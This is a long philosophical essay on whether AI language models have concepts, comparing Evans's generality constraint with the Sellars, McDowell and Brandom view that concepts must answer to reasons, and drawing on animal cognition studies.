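# Responsiveness to reasons as a test of whether AI systems have concepts

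## Two tests for having concepts

A concept is what a thinker uses in taking something to be of a certain kind, such as red, a dog or a debt. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have one. Much of the debate has been about infants and animals, which can find their way around the world but cannot put their thoughts into words. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the opposite case. They produce fluent language, and the dispute is over whether there is any thought behind it.

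Beliefs and perceptions have content, meaning that they represent the world as being a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the example of someone who believes that a car is parked in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same situation in terms of particles, but that would misreport the belief, because the believer was not thinking about particles. Conceptual content is content that a belief or perception can have only if its holder has the concepts needed to specify it. Nonconceptual content does not require its holder to have those concepts. The usual candidate is colour vision. Most people can see the difference between two very close shades of red, which philosophers label red27 and red29, but have only the concept *red* for both. If their experience represents the exact shade, it represents something for which they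 have no concept.

These definitions assume that we know what it is to have a concept. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Robert Brandom approaches that question by comparing a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things, and a person who reports that a ball is red. All three respond reliably to one kind of thing, as does a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others, but only the person has a concept of what they are responding to. Brandom finds it easy but uninformative to say that the person is *aware* of the colour or understands the word, because this names the difference without explaining it. Philosophers have offered two fuller explanations, and each yields a test.

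### Recombining thoughts

The British philosopher Gareth Evans held, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), that thoughts have parts and that a thinker must be able to put the parts together in new ways. Evans called this the generality constraint. Let *a* and *b* stand for two things, and *F* and *G* for two properties:

*If someone can think that a is F and that b is G, then that person can also think that a is G and that b is F.*

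In *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, Josefa Toribio gives the example that someone who can think that Mary is tall and that John is intelligent must also be able to think that Mary is intelligent and that John is tall. Two names and two predicates make four thoughts. Ten of each would make a hundred, and the thinker would need only twenty abilities to have them all. Evans's own wording of the requirement is broader: whoever can think that *a* is *F* must have the resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* of which that person has a conception.

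Evans bases the constraint on those separate abilities. On his account, someone who thinks that Mary is tall uses an ability to think of Mary and a grasp of what it is to be tall, either of which could be used in other thoughts. We can divide the parrot's "That's red" into two parts, but for the parrot it is a single trained noise, and nothing in the bird corresponds to either word. Likewise, the thermostat cannot represent the room separately from its being cold.

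Evans requires a capacity to think the recombined thought, which is more than a capacity to utter the sentence. A spreadsheet can produce all four sentences about Mary and John. Sentences are at best evidence of thoughts, and how good the evidence is depends on what produces them. Evans meant the constraint as a limit on which thoughts we may attribute to anyone. Laura Duhau recounts in *Conceptuality and Generality* (2009) that later writers turned it into a test. They disagree about what to apply it to, with some testing whole creatures and others testing single mental states or contents. They also disagree about whether meeting it is necessary for thought. Evans's followers hold that nothing could count as a thought without meeting it. Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking has a language-like structure, believed that all actual thinkers meet it but that this could have been otherwise.

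Duhau quotes the philosopher Richard Heck's distinction between a weak and a strong form of the constraint. The weak form describes only a pattern, in which anyone who can have certain thoughts can also have certain others. A creature might show that pattern by luck, or because it has a separate ability for each thought. The strong form requires that the pattern hold *because* the ability to think that *a* is *F* breaks down into an ability to think of *a* and an ability to think of things as *F*. An outside observer can see the pattern but will find it harder to determine what explains it.

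Duhau doubts that the constraint can separate thought from perception, as several philosophers have claimed. Heck had argued that beliefs meet it and perceptual states do not, and that the two therefore have different kinds of content. Duhau replies that the result depends on how much recombination we demand. If each part of a state need only combine with one other part to make a new state, perception easily meets the constraint, since someone who sees one patch as a very specific blue could presumably see another patch as that same blue. If every part must combine with every other, belief fails as well, because nobody can believe "Sky Mary kites run".

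The intermediate readings also have problems. One requires that every subject combine with every predicate, perhaps excluding pairs that make no sense together. Perception fails this version only because it has the grammar of language built into it, and we already knew that seeing is not a language. Another reading divides the mind into modules, or special-purpose mechanisms, and requires that parts recombine across them. No state has parts that recombine across all modules. If only some modules are required, perception does well enough, since what we see feeds into what we believe. Duhau leaves open whether a better reading exists.

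This is a good objection to Heck, who needed the difference to be an empirical discovery rather than true by definition. It has less force elsewhere. Toribio notes that some philosophers think perception also has conceptual content, and they expect it to meet the constraint. Some representations seem to lack the right structure. Toribio cites Fodor's example of a picture of three giraffes, whose parts each depict part of the scene, but which cannot be negated by another picture. Still, given Duhau's argument, saying that a system "passes the generality constraint" means little unless one adds how much recombination it managed, and among which parts.

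### Answering to reasons

The rival test grew out of a remark about knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), where the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars considers someone who looks at a green object and says "This is green". What Sellars, following H. H. Price, calls the thermometer view holds that these words express knowledge as long as the speaker tends to say them when, and only when, a green object is present in standard conditions. Sellars sets two conditions for knowledge. First, the report must have authority, meaning that others can infer from it that something green is present. A well-trained parrot meets this condition. Second, the speaker must recognise this authority, and so must know that saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in normal light, which requires knowing a good deal else.

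According to Sellars, when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describe it empirically. In this space, people justify what they say and are able to do so. The space of reasons is thus a network of relations in which claims justify, support or exclude one another.

If every observation depends on knowing that one's reports are reliable, a regress seems to make a first observation impossible. Sellars answers that the speaker needs this knowledge only when making the current report. A person today can cite remembered cases as evidence of reliability, even if the same words were only a verbal habit in those cases. Concept use can therefore grow out of conditioning, so the fact that a parrot was trained does not show that it lacks concepts. The same should hold for a machine, at least in principle.

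Brandom treats concepts as roles in reasoning, so a response has conceptual content only if it figures in the practice of making claims and of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot that says "That's red", Brandom points out, does not treat this as incompatible with "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". On this account, nobody can have just one concept, because grasping one means knowing some of its connections with others. John McDowell reaches a similar demand through perception, arguing that content must answer to reasons.

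On the test one can draw from these philosophers, a state has conceptual content only if it is answerable to reasons, meaning that its holder can justify it, draw its consequences, and give it up when someone refutes it. The last ability matters as much as the others. For Sellars, empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy". But giving up claims is not enough. Brandom's *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* equates being rational with sensitivity to the force of reasons, which includes telling good ones from bad. A parrot that stopped saying "red" whenever its trainer frowned would be revising its reports, but not in response to a reason.

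Many find the test too demanding, because if justifying requires language, then infants and animals have no concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. The first is that a concept-user may need only to make judgments that are in fact justified, without being able to justify them. The second is that one may be able to identify the justification for a judgment without communicating it. Which creatures pass the test depends on which of these replies, if any, one accepts.

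### Where the tests disagree

The two tests give the same verdict on the parrot, the thermostat and the person. They need not always agree.

| | Answers to reasons | Does not answer to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Recombines freely** | A person who reports that a ball is red | A program that joins every name on a list to every predicate |
| **Does not recombine freely** | A creature that weighs evidence about hidden food and about nothing else | A thermostat; a parrot that says "That's red" |

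The program in the upper right prints "Mary is tall" and then "Mary is not tall". It has no grounds for either sentence and withdraws neither. A follower of Evans will object that the program does not pass the first test, because it only prints sentences and the constraint is about thoughts. That is fair, but we can build the program so that it has one internal state for each name and another for each predicate, and combines them to make its sentences. It then has the sort of structure that Heck's strong form requires. If we still refuse to call the combined states thoughts, we need some other justification. The most natural one is that the program cannot reason with them, which makes the first test depend on the second.

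Real animals come close to the creature in the lower left of the table. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. A weak clue might be the sound of a treat inside a shaken box, and a strong clue a direct view of the treat, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and changed it when that evidence was stronger, as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the animals represent the evidence and weigh it. The task concerned only the location of a reward, so it provides little evidence about whether a chimpanzee could do the same on another subject. The creature in the table is an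 idealisation that could not do so.

Susan Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, describes such cases as islands of practical rationality, where an animal can act for reasons of its own that are tied to one setting. Hurley's *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) allows that such reasons require some connection among the animal's states and the possibility of a mistake, but denies that every state must be available for inference with every other. Sellars and Brandom would be stricter. Brandom's *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* explains that what matters to Sellars is the line between sentience and sapience, which puts a feeling animal on the same side as a measuring device. On their view the lower left cell is probably empty, but anyone who accepts either of the milder replies about justification can put something in it.

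### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide building a chatbot into two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run text and code from the internet, often trillions of words, through the network. At each point the network computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error in these predictions. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

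In posttraining, developers first train the base model on sample prompts with suitable responses. People then rank alternative responses, and further training favours the kind they prefer. The aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models also learn to write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer. The model uses each token it writes as input for the next, so it can work through problems that take too many successive steps to solve in a single pass.

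The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Some critics overlook this, and ignore the later training, when they infer from the first stage that a model only predicts text. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Sellars's point about conditioning similarly implies that the origin of a verbal habit does not settle what the habit has become.

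Researchers have tried something like the first test on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They train a network on artificial data in which, for instance, a word occurs only as the subject of a sentence, and then test it on sentences where the word is the object. Millière and Buckner report that transformers are nearly perfect at recombining known words within familiar structures. Transformers at first failed almost completely on structures absent from training, but later work attributed much of this failure to quirks of the benchmark, and scores rose considerably once researchers removed them. Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. On certain tasks, language models tag entities and their attributes with vectors that bind one to the other, which is closer to Heck's strong form than any score could be. By the standard of the table, language models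 belong somewhere in the upper row, though perhaps not at its far end.

It is much harder to say whether language models pass the second test. A chatbot asked why it made a claim will produce a justification, and when given a counterexample it will often withdraw the claim and correct what depended on it. If only behaviour counts, that is enough to pass. Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether the correlations that a model learns from text amount to real inferential roles or "merely simulate those roles" without their normative force. The answer depends largely on what reasoning requires. Paul Boghossian requires that a reasoner take the premises to justify the conclusion, and on an account like that the case for language models is tenuous. The case is more promising if reasoning needs only general procedures that work on structured representations of any subject. It remains unclear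 whether a model that abandons a claim after a good argument against it is responding to a reason or reproducing what people do when they respond to one.

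## McDowell's argument that content must answer to reasons

Sellars introduced the space of reasons when writing about knowledge. John McDowell, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, asks the more basic question of how a thought can be about the world at all. Even a wrong guess about tomorrow's weather, which isn't knowledge, is about the weather. In *Mind and World* (1994), based on his 1991 Oxford lectures, McDowell argues that our thoughts can be about the world only if they answer to reasons, and only if experience supplies some of those reasons. If he is right, a system that did not answer to reasons would have no thoughts about the world to recombine.

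### The argument

Pietroski (1996), in *Critical Notice*, warns that the book is a hard read, but its main argument fits into five steps:

1. A belief about the world is correct or incorrect depending on how the world is, so thinking must be answerable to the world.
2. The world bears on our thinking through experience, so beliefs about the world must be open to rational criticism by experience.
3. A bare causal impact on the senses can bring about a belief, and can excuse someone for holding it, but cannot justify it.
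4. Whatever justifies a belief does so by implying it or making it probable, or through some similar relation, and such relations hold only between things that have conceptual content.
5. Experience must therefore have conceptual content. It must already draw on the concepts that the same person would use in making a judgement.

The third step depends on the difference between an excuse and a justification. Suppose a blow to the head leaves a man convinced that it is raining. Nobody could blame him for the belief, but the blow is no evidence of rain. McDowell thinks many philosophers have treated sensation like such a blow and then expected it to serve as evidence. Sellars called this mistake the Myth of the Given. The myth takes several forms, and the relevant one here is that sensory input not yet shaped by concepts can be a reason for a belief.

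In a 1999 lecture that Willaschek (2000) published in *Reason and Nature*, McDowell compares a raw sensation to a dent in a wax tablet. The dent itself is not a reason for anything. An expert could study it and work out what had made it, but the expert's reason for believing something would be a fact about the dent, and one must grasp a fact in thought before one can reason from it. McDowell says that replacing the wax with an elaborate story about nerves and brain cells would make no difference.

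The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that raw sensation cannot justify a belief, but rejected the second step. He held that experience only causes beliefs, and that only another belief can justify a belief. McDowell objects that thinking would then have nothing outside itself to answer to, since beliefs can fit together perfectly and still have lost touch with the world. Davidson's reply was that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, because otherwise we could not interpret them as beliefs at all. Even a brain that had always been in a vat, wired to a computer, would have mostly true beliefs, though they would be about its electronic surroundings. McDowell finds this more dizzying than reassuring, because it protects the truth of our beliefs by making us less sure what they are. Pietroski is less impressed by McDowell's objection, because someone who accepts Davidson's whole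 account of interpretation has no obvious reason to keep worrying that thought is out of touch with reality.

McDowell argues by elimination. If raw sensation cannot justify beliefs, and beliefs cannot be justified by other beliefs alone, then experience must be conceptual. The argument works only if no other position is available.

### Spontaneity and second nature

McDowell uses Kant's word "spontaneity" for the active side of thinking, not for acting on impulse. To judge is to make up one's mind about how things are, and a thinker remains free to change it when there is reason to. McDowell says thinkers also have a "standing obligation" to keep asking whether their beliefs, and even the concepts in them, are sound.

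Pietroski illustrates the point with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. They look at the same scene, but only Holmes concludes that a snake killed the victim. Holmes has reasons for his conclusion, and Watson changes his mind once he sees them. Describing the two men only as systems that respond differently to the same stimulus leaves this out.

Perception is not free in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. That person cannot choose how the lines look but can refuse to believe that they are unequal. McDowell therefore says that perception "actualizes" conceptual capacities, whereas judgement exercises them. The illusion also gives some support to the idea that experience has the same kind of content as belief. If I have reason to reject an appearance as false, it must present something as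 being the case that conflicts with what I believe.

Lack of control also does not remove all responsibility. Replying to critics in Willaschek's volume, McDowell imagines someone who lived through the Salem witch trials and used to see certain women as witches. The experiences were involuntary, but this person may later feel guilty about them. The guilt makes sense because someone who reflected properly would have given up the concept of a witch. On this account, something does trigger conceptual capacities in perception, but they are not dispositions that the right stimulus triggers automatically.

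Such freedom may seem to have no place in nature, if nature is whatever happens according to natural laws. McDowell answers that people acquire a second nature. In learning a language, a child also learns what counts as a reason for what, and from then on responds to reasons as a matter of course. This is a normal part of human maturing, like puberty, and is not supernatural. Training alone is not enough to make an animal responsive to reasons. A dog that has learned to roll over on command has a second nature too, but its rolling over can be explained in the same way as its chasing squirrels.

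McDowell declines to explain in detail how upbringing produces responsiveness to reasons, because he thinks it is enough to show that the process isn't supernatural. That may reassure someone who worried that it was, but it doesn't help us tell whether a quite different process, such as training a machine, could have the same result.

McDowell has since revised two claims in *Mind and World*. In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* (2018), he withdraws the suggestion that we can make sense of things only by finding reasons for them or by bringing them under natural laws. A good deal of animal behaviour fits neither description. He had also claimed that to see is to see *that* something is so, and that the content of an experience is what a sentence would express. He gave this up in *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008). Someone who knows birds may see at a glance that the one in front of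 them is a cardinal, while a companion who knows nothing about birds has an experience just like it. McDowell now thinks that the concept of a cardinal need not be part of the experience, and that the experience does not make a claim, although the perceiver can put what it presents into words.

*Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) defends the original view against both changes to the account of experience. The later view still treats experience as conceptual, but it makes the fourth step of the argument somewhat less secure. Implication and probability relate one claim to another, so if an experience can justify a belief without containing a claim, it is less obvious that only conceptual things can justify beliefs.

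### Reasons that are not conceptual

Some philosophers agree with McDowell that experience gives us reasons but deny that it must be conceptual to do so. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck considers the belief that a cup is yellow. On the simplest account of how experience justifies this belief, I see that the cup is yellow and then believe the very thing I see. Heck calls this importing the content of perception into thought. It makes justification easy to understand, but it also means that anything in my experience for which I had no concept could play no part in my reasoning.

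Heck does not accept that consequence, or that the look of the cup merely causes the belief. When I say that I believe the cup is yellow because of how it looks, I am giving my reason. Heck also rejects the idea that I first think about my own experience and then draw a conclusion about the cup. Heck therefore denies the fourth step. Reasoning, Heck argues, can include states with nonconceptual content, and a perception of this kind can stand in a rational relation to a belief.

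The philosopher Jerry Fodor suspected a confusion here between justifying a claim and justifying someone in making it. Heck replies that the cup's *seeming* yellow is different from my *believing* that it seems yellow. My belief about how the cup seems cannot be my reason for believing that it is yellow, but this does not rule out the seeming itself as my reason.

Heck also separates two claims that people may be making when they call perception nonconceptual. The first is that a person can perceive something without having the concepts needed to describe it. The second is that perceptions and beliefs have different kinds of content. The example of the two shades of red supports only the first claim. McDowell's argument counts only against the second, since it concerns the kind of content that can justify a belief. The definition of conceptual content used so far depends on the concepts that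 the holder has, so McDowell needs something more to reach his conclusion under that definition.

Christopher Peacocke (2001) raises a different objection in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* He asks how someone can learn the concept of a pyramid by being shown one. The experience must give the learner enough reason to call the thing a pyramid, or the concept would not be one that we apply by looking. But the experience cannot already include the concept, or the lesson would be unnecessary. Peacocke concludes that someone can see a thing as pyramid-shaped without having the concept, and that seeing it this way makes it rational to judge that it is a pyramid.

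McDowell could say that the learner sees the pyramid through simpler concepts, such as *that shape*. *Mind and World* treats fine shades of colour in much the same way. Anyone who sees a shade can think of it as "that shade", and this counts as a concept if the person can recognise the shade again, even if only briefly. Peacocke objects that people can distinguish more shades than they can remember, and that nobody can *recognise* a shade on first seeing it, though the shade already looks a definite way. A person may also see a specific shape without having the general concept of shape. McDowell's reply is weakest for infants, who at some point must learn a first concept without any simpler ones to use.

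McDowell replies to both critics that a reason must be something the thinker can take as a reason. *Mind and World* gives the example of a skilled cyclist going round a bend. We can explain why the cyclist's small adjustments are the right ones for staying upright, but the cyclist does not make them for a reason, because the cyclist has no view about them. McDowell thinks a nonconceptual experience would guide belief in the same way. The resulting beliefs might be the right ones to have, but the thinker could not say or even consider what supported them.

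Peacocke accepts that we must be able to examine our reasons, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that the reasons themselves are conceptual. We can ask whether something's looking *that way* is a reason to think it square. The words "that way" express a concept, but the look they refer to need not be conceptual. We can answer the question using the same ability we use to judge shapes by looking, without working through a theory of our own mental states.

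I think Peacocke has the stronger argument about perception. The need to examine one's reasons does not show that everything one examines is conceptual, so the fifth step does not follow. But Peacocke's thinker still uses concepts to ask the question and makes judgements that respond to experience as evidence. A thinker's beliefs must still answer to reasons, even if some of those reasons are not conceptual.

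### Animals and infants

A cat seems to see that a table is near and that its top is flat. Peacocke attributes to McDowell the view, which he calls the hard line, that no animal without concepts has perceptions with the same kind of content as ours. McDowell accepts that animals have feelings and something close to a point of view, but denies that they experience an objective world. Peacocke finds this hard to believe and thinks that the cat's experience and ours have nonconceptual content in common.

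Even so, Peacocke grants McDowell part of the point. An animal might see three trees standing in a line, remember this, and abandon the belief if the trees no longer line up when it walks to one side, though no other kind of evidence could ever affect the belief. By contrast, someone with the concept of a straight line is open to any relevant evidence, including kinds they have never come across. A child who lays a stick along some objects to check that they line up already shows this openness. Peacocke holds that this openness is part of thinking of the world as objective, and that having perceptions does not guarantee it.

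Susan Hurley objects that reasons for action need not be conceptual, even if reasons for belief must be, and she takes reasons for action to be more basic. On her view, an animal acts for its own reasons if it can pursue one goal by different means and use one means for different goals, and can make mistakes in doing so. These abilities come in degrees. Rats keep approaching the place where food normally appears even if approaching it makes the experimenter withhold the food, but they press a lever less once pressing stops producing food. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, whom Hurley cites, count only the lever pressing as intentional.

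Her best example is a chimpanzee named Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave the sweets in that dish to another chimpanzee and those in the other dish to Sheba. Sheba got more by pointing to the smaller amount, but kept pointing to the larger one. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, but went back to choosing the larger amount when the sweets returned. It looks as though Sheba had a reason for choosing less, but could act on it only when the dishes held numerals.

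Hurley thinks a later experiment counts against the possibility that Sheba knew what to do all along but could not resist the sweets. When Boysen offered sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other, three of five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, even though sweets should be harder to resist when the alternative is not sweet. The other two did no better than chance, and Hurley leaves the question open.

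People have similar limits. In a well-known card puzzle, 90 to 95 per cent fail to pick the cards that would test a simple "if" rule, yet people do well when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Hurley still credits people with concepts, because their language is evidence of a general ability that they do not always use. We usually lack such evidence for animals, so it is hard to tell whether an animal's ability works in only one setting or is a general one that it has not used elsewhere.

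McDowell can accept almost everything in these cases. An animal that runs from a predator is doing what makes sense in its situation, and is in some way justified in taking itself to be in danger. But it cannot ask whether the danger is a reason to run. McDowell thinks this takes language, because someone who can say how things are can also consider what follows. The animal responds to something that is in fact a reason, but does not respond to it *as* a reason. McDowell considers this a difference in kind, although he sees forerunners of reasoning in how an animal's goals and awareness guide its behaviour.

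This difference remains even though Hurley requires that the animal be able to make mistakes. In her account, an action counts as a mistake partly because of the animal's evolutionary history and surroundings, and the animal need not be able to notice it, whereas McDowell's thinker must be able to wonder whether it has gone wrong. The dispute is about what it takes for a reason to be one's own, and an experiment with sweets seems unlikely to settle that.

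McDowell's view is more open to objection on reasons for belief. He says that these, unlike the simplest reasons for action, have no counterpart in the lives of animals that lack language. The chimpanzees that Schleihauf and colleagues tested appear to be a counterexample, since they kept or changed a belief according to the strength of the evidence. McDowell could reply that weighing evidence is not the same as asking whether something *is* evidence. That would defend the difference in kind, but the claim that there is no counterpart at all looks too strong.

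The complaint that the test is too demanding is partly about terminology. McDowell describes reserving "conceptual" for language users as a choice of terminology, and has no factual disagreement with someone who says that a fleeing animal has the concept of danger. Hurley likewise says that her position could be put in terms of partial concepts. Kim Sterelny's *Charting control-space* raises a more general worry about the vocabulary. Sterelny agrees with Hurley that there is much between a reasoning agent and a bundle of habits, but doubts that everyday psychological terms are the right ones for describing it. Whether a creature can step back from what moves it, however, is a factual question. An infant presumably cannot do so yet, and on McDowell's account it begins to think in the full sense as it learns to.

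### What a machine would need

McDowell ties these abilities to growing up with a language, but the five steps concern what a thinker can do and not how it came to be able to do it. They would require the following of any machine:

- Openness to the world. Something must reach the machine from the world that counts for or against what it holds. An input that merely causes an output is a dent in the wax. Peacocke would allow the input to be nonconceptual, provided that the machine's judgements were rationally sensitive to it.
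- The power to revise. The machine must be able to give up a claim because there is reason to, even when the reason is of a kind that it has not met before. It must also be able to question the concepts in which it makes its claims, as the witness at Salem should have done. A stimulus that automatically switches it from one answer to another is not enough.
- A grasp of reasons as reasons. The machine must be able to consider whatever inclines it towards an answer, ask whether that really supports the answer, and let the result decide what it goes on to hold. Hurley would not require this of an agent that only acts, but McDowell requires it of anything that has concepts in the strict sense.

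## Brandom's account of concepts as roles in reasoning

McDowell thinks that a thinker must be able to take a reason as a reason, but he says little about how this works for particular claims. Robert Brandom, his colleague at Pittsburgh, gives a more detailed account. *Making It Explicit* starts from conversation, where people make claims, ask each other for reasons and take claims back. On this account, a claim's content depends on what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes.

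### Labels and descriptions

In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) imagines a wand whose handle lights up whenever it points at something "grivey". Cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and window shades are not. Someone with the wand can soon apply the word without error, yet doesn't know what they have learned about a cat by finding it grivey. Nothing follows from its being grivey, so the word is only a label and not a description. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are also mere labels until the person clearing the attic learns that the owner used red for boxes to throw away, green for those to keep and yellow for those to look through again.

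Brandom takes from the British philosopher Michael Dummett the idea that the use of an expression has two sides: the circumstances in which it is right to apply it and the consequences of applying it. An account that considers only one side misses differences in meaning. For example, "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" are appropriate in the same circumstances, but only the first implies that lightning is not about to strike the speaker.

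Few such consequences follow from logic alone. "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton, so Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh" is a good inference because of the concepts *west* and *east*. Sellars called this a material inference. We could make it logically valid by adding a premise about how east and west are related, but Brandom denies that it needs one. On his view, people must already treat some inferences as good in practice, and the word "if" then lets them state what they were doing. In *Analytic Pragmatism and Universal LX Vocabulary*, Samuels and Scharp (2017) explain how a speaker could learn the word. Someone who is ready to assert *q* whenever they are ready to assert *p* can already do what "if *p*, then *q*" requires. They reject the special status that Brandom gives logical words, but they grant for the sake of argument that nobody could use any vocabulary without being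 able to infer.

Brandom therefore regards the grasp of a concept's connections as a practical skill, which people can have without being able to state the rules.

### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

For Brandom, making a claim is something like making a promise. The speaker takes on a commitment and becomes responsible for the claim and whatever follows from it, including consequences the speaker has not noticed. Entitlement is the right to a commitment. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, for example by insisting on it after every argument for it has failed.

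*Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* uses commitment and entitlement to distinguish stronger and weaker kinds of inference. The stronger kind passes on commitment from premises to conclusion. If someone says that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour, a listener who believes that all the yachts there are sloops will take the speaker to be committed to its being a sloop, whether or not the speaker knows this. The weaker kind passes on only entitlement. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to expect fine weather the next day, but does not commit the sailor to it, because the barometer may be falling.

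Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Brandom's example pairs the claim that the speaker will work at the office all day tomorrow with the claim that the speaker will drive a friend to the airport that afternoon. A careless person can promise both, and is then committed to both but entitled to neither.

This is an advantage over theories that define a belief by what it causes, which have trouble explaining how one person could hold two beliefs that cause incompatible behaviour. Brandom describes a microbiologist who infers from a patient's symptoms that some bacteria are *E. coli*, which a certain stain does not turn purple. She applies the stain and they turn purple. She now has incompatible commitments through no fault of her own, and the contradiction does not show that she lacks the concepts. She has to change something, but the meanings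 of her words do not settle whether to doubt the symptoms or the stain. Likewise, a contradiction should be only weak evidence that any speaker we test lacks concepts, and we learn more from how the speaker repairs it.

Incompatibility also gives Brandom a definition of entailment:

*p entails q when everything incompatible with q is incompatible with p.*

Let *p* be "Rex is a dog" and *q* be "Rex is a mammal", and compare them with some other claims:

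| Claim | Incompatible with "Rex is a mammal"? | Incompatible with "Rex is a dog"? |
|---|---|---|
| Rex is a squid | Yes | Yes |
| Rex is a lizard | Yes | Yes |
| Rex is a cat | No | Yes |
| Rex is asleep | No | No |

Every row with a "yes" in the middle column also has one in the right-hand column, and this would remain true however many rows we added. "Rex is a dog" therefore entails "Rex is a mammal". "Rex is a mammal" does not entail "Rex is a dog", because being a cat rules out being a dog but not being a mammal. The first entailment also holds for imaginary cases, so even if Rex is a goldfish, he would be a mammal if he were a dog.

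The definition helps explain how people can be committed to things they have never thought about. The standard way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it. Someone who says that Rex is a lizard challenges both the claim that he is a mammal and the claim that he is a dog. Every other challenge to "Rex is a mammal" also challenges "Rex is a dog", so nobody can defend "Rex is a dog" against all challenges without defending "Rex is a mammal" too. Anyone who says that Rex is a dog has therefore taken on responsibility for the claim that he is a mammal. Brandom argues in a similar way that any inference that passes on commitment also passes on entitlement, unless something else the speaker holds prevents it. The red sky example shows that an inference can pass on entitlement without passing on commitment.

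### Keeping score

Brandom compares conversation to a game in which all the participants keep score. The score is a record of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. When someone makes an assertion, a listener updates the speaker's score in three steps:

1. Add the claim to the speaker's commitments, along with everything that the listener thinks it commits the speaker to.
2. Add to the speaker's entitlements whatever the listener thinks the claim gives a right to.
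3. Remove the speaker's entitlement to any claim that is incompatible with one of the speaker's commitments.

The content of a sentence is then, roughly, the difference that asserting it would make to each possible score.

In Brandom's example, the facts that a berry is red and that it is a raspberry together make it appropriate to call the berry ripe, though neither would do so alone. If the berry is a blackberry, its being red supports the opposite conclusion, because blackberries are red before they ripen and turn black. Suppose that Ruth and Tom find a berry. The table shows Ruth's score, kept by a listener who knows that a ripe raspberry is hollow when picked because it slips off its core, whereas a blackberry keeps its core.

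| What happens | Ruth's commitments | Ruth's entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ruth points at the berry and says that it is a raspberry and that it is red. | Raspberry; red | Raspberry; red; ripe, which she has not yet claimed |
| 2. Ruth concludes that it is ripe. | Raspberry; red; ripe; will come away hollow, which she has not noticed | All four |
| 3. Tom picks it and says that it is a blackberry, because the core came away with it. | The same four | Red; the other three are in doubt until she answers Tom |
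| 4. Ruth looks and agrees that the core came away. | The same four; has its core | Red |
| 5. Ruth takes back "raspberry" and "ripe" and says that it is a blackberry. | Red; has its core; blackberry | The same three; unripe, which she has not yet claimed |

At the second turn Ruth becomes responsible for a prediction she has not thought of, and Tom's discovery refutes it. His challenge obliges her to defend her claim. If she ignored him, she would lose authority. Until then, Tom or anyone else could have repeated that the berry was a raspberry and, if asked for a reason, referred the questioner to Ruth. Brandom treats this right to rely on another person's word as part of what an assertion is.

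The fourth turn is like the microbiologist's discovery. Ruth is now committed to the claims that the berry is hollow and that it has a core. Under the third step she is entitled to neither, although she can see the core. She recovers her entitlement by giving something up. The rules require this but let her choose what to give up. She could have kept "raspberry" and given up only "ripe", since an unripe raspberry may also come away with its core.

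Ruth never takes back "red", but by the end it supports a different conclusion. Someone who had only memorised that red berries are ripe would have trouble at the last turn. A good way to test whether a speaker has a concept might therefore be to change the surrounding claims and check whether the speaker's conclusions change with them.

Suppose instead that Tom had only asked "Are you sure?" On Brandom's account, a competent speaker's assertion has authority by default, and keeps it until someone challenges it with an incompatible claim to which they are at least as entitled. Tom's question contains no such claim, so it is an empty challenge and leaves the score as it was. It may prompt Ruth to look again, but if she withdrew her claim merely because he asked, she would be giving up a claim to which she was still entitled. Brandom calls asserting an incompatible claim the paradigm of a challenge,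 which leaves room for other kinds, and a botanist's request for Ruth's grounds might be one.

Each participant in the game keeps score using their own beliefs about what follows from what, and there is no official scorer. For example, a listener who knew nothing about the cores of raspberries would not have attributed the fourth commitment to Ruth.

### Moves into language and out of it

Ruth saw that the berry was red rather than inferring it. Brandom, following Sellars, calls this a language-entry move, in which a speaker responds to a situation by taking on a commitment. The parrot that says "That's red" responds to the same situation without taking on a commitment.

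If Tom thinks Ruth reports colours reliably, he accepts the inference from her saying that something is red to its being red, and he counts everyone as entitled to repeat the claim. He can still reject a particular report if he knows that the light is strange and she does not. Other people can therefore use her reliability as a reason for accepting what she reports.

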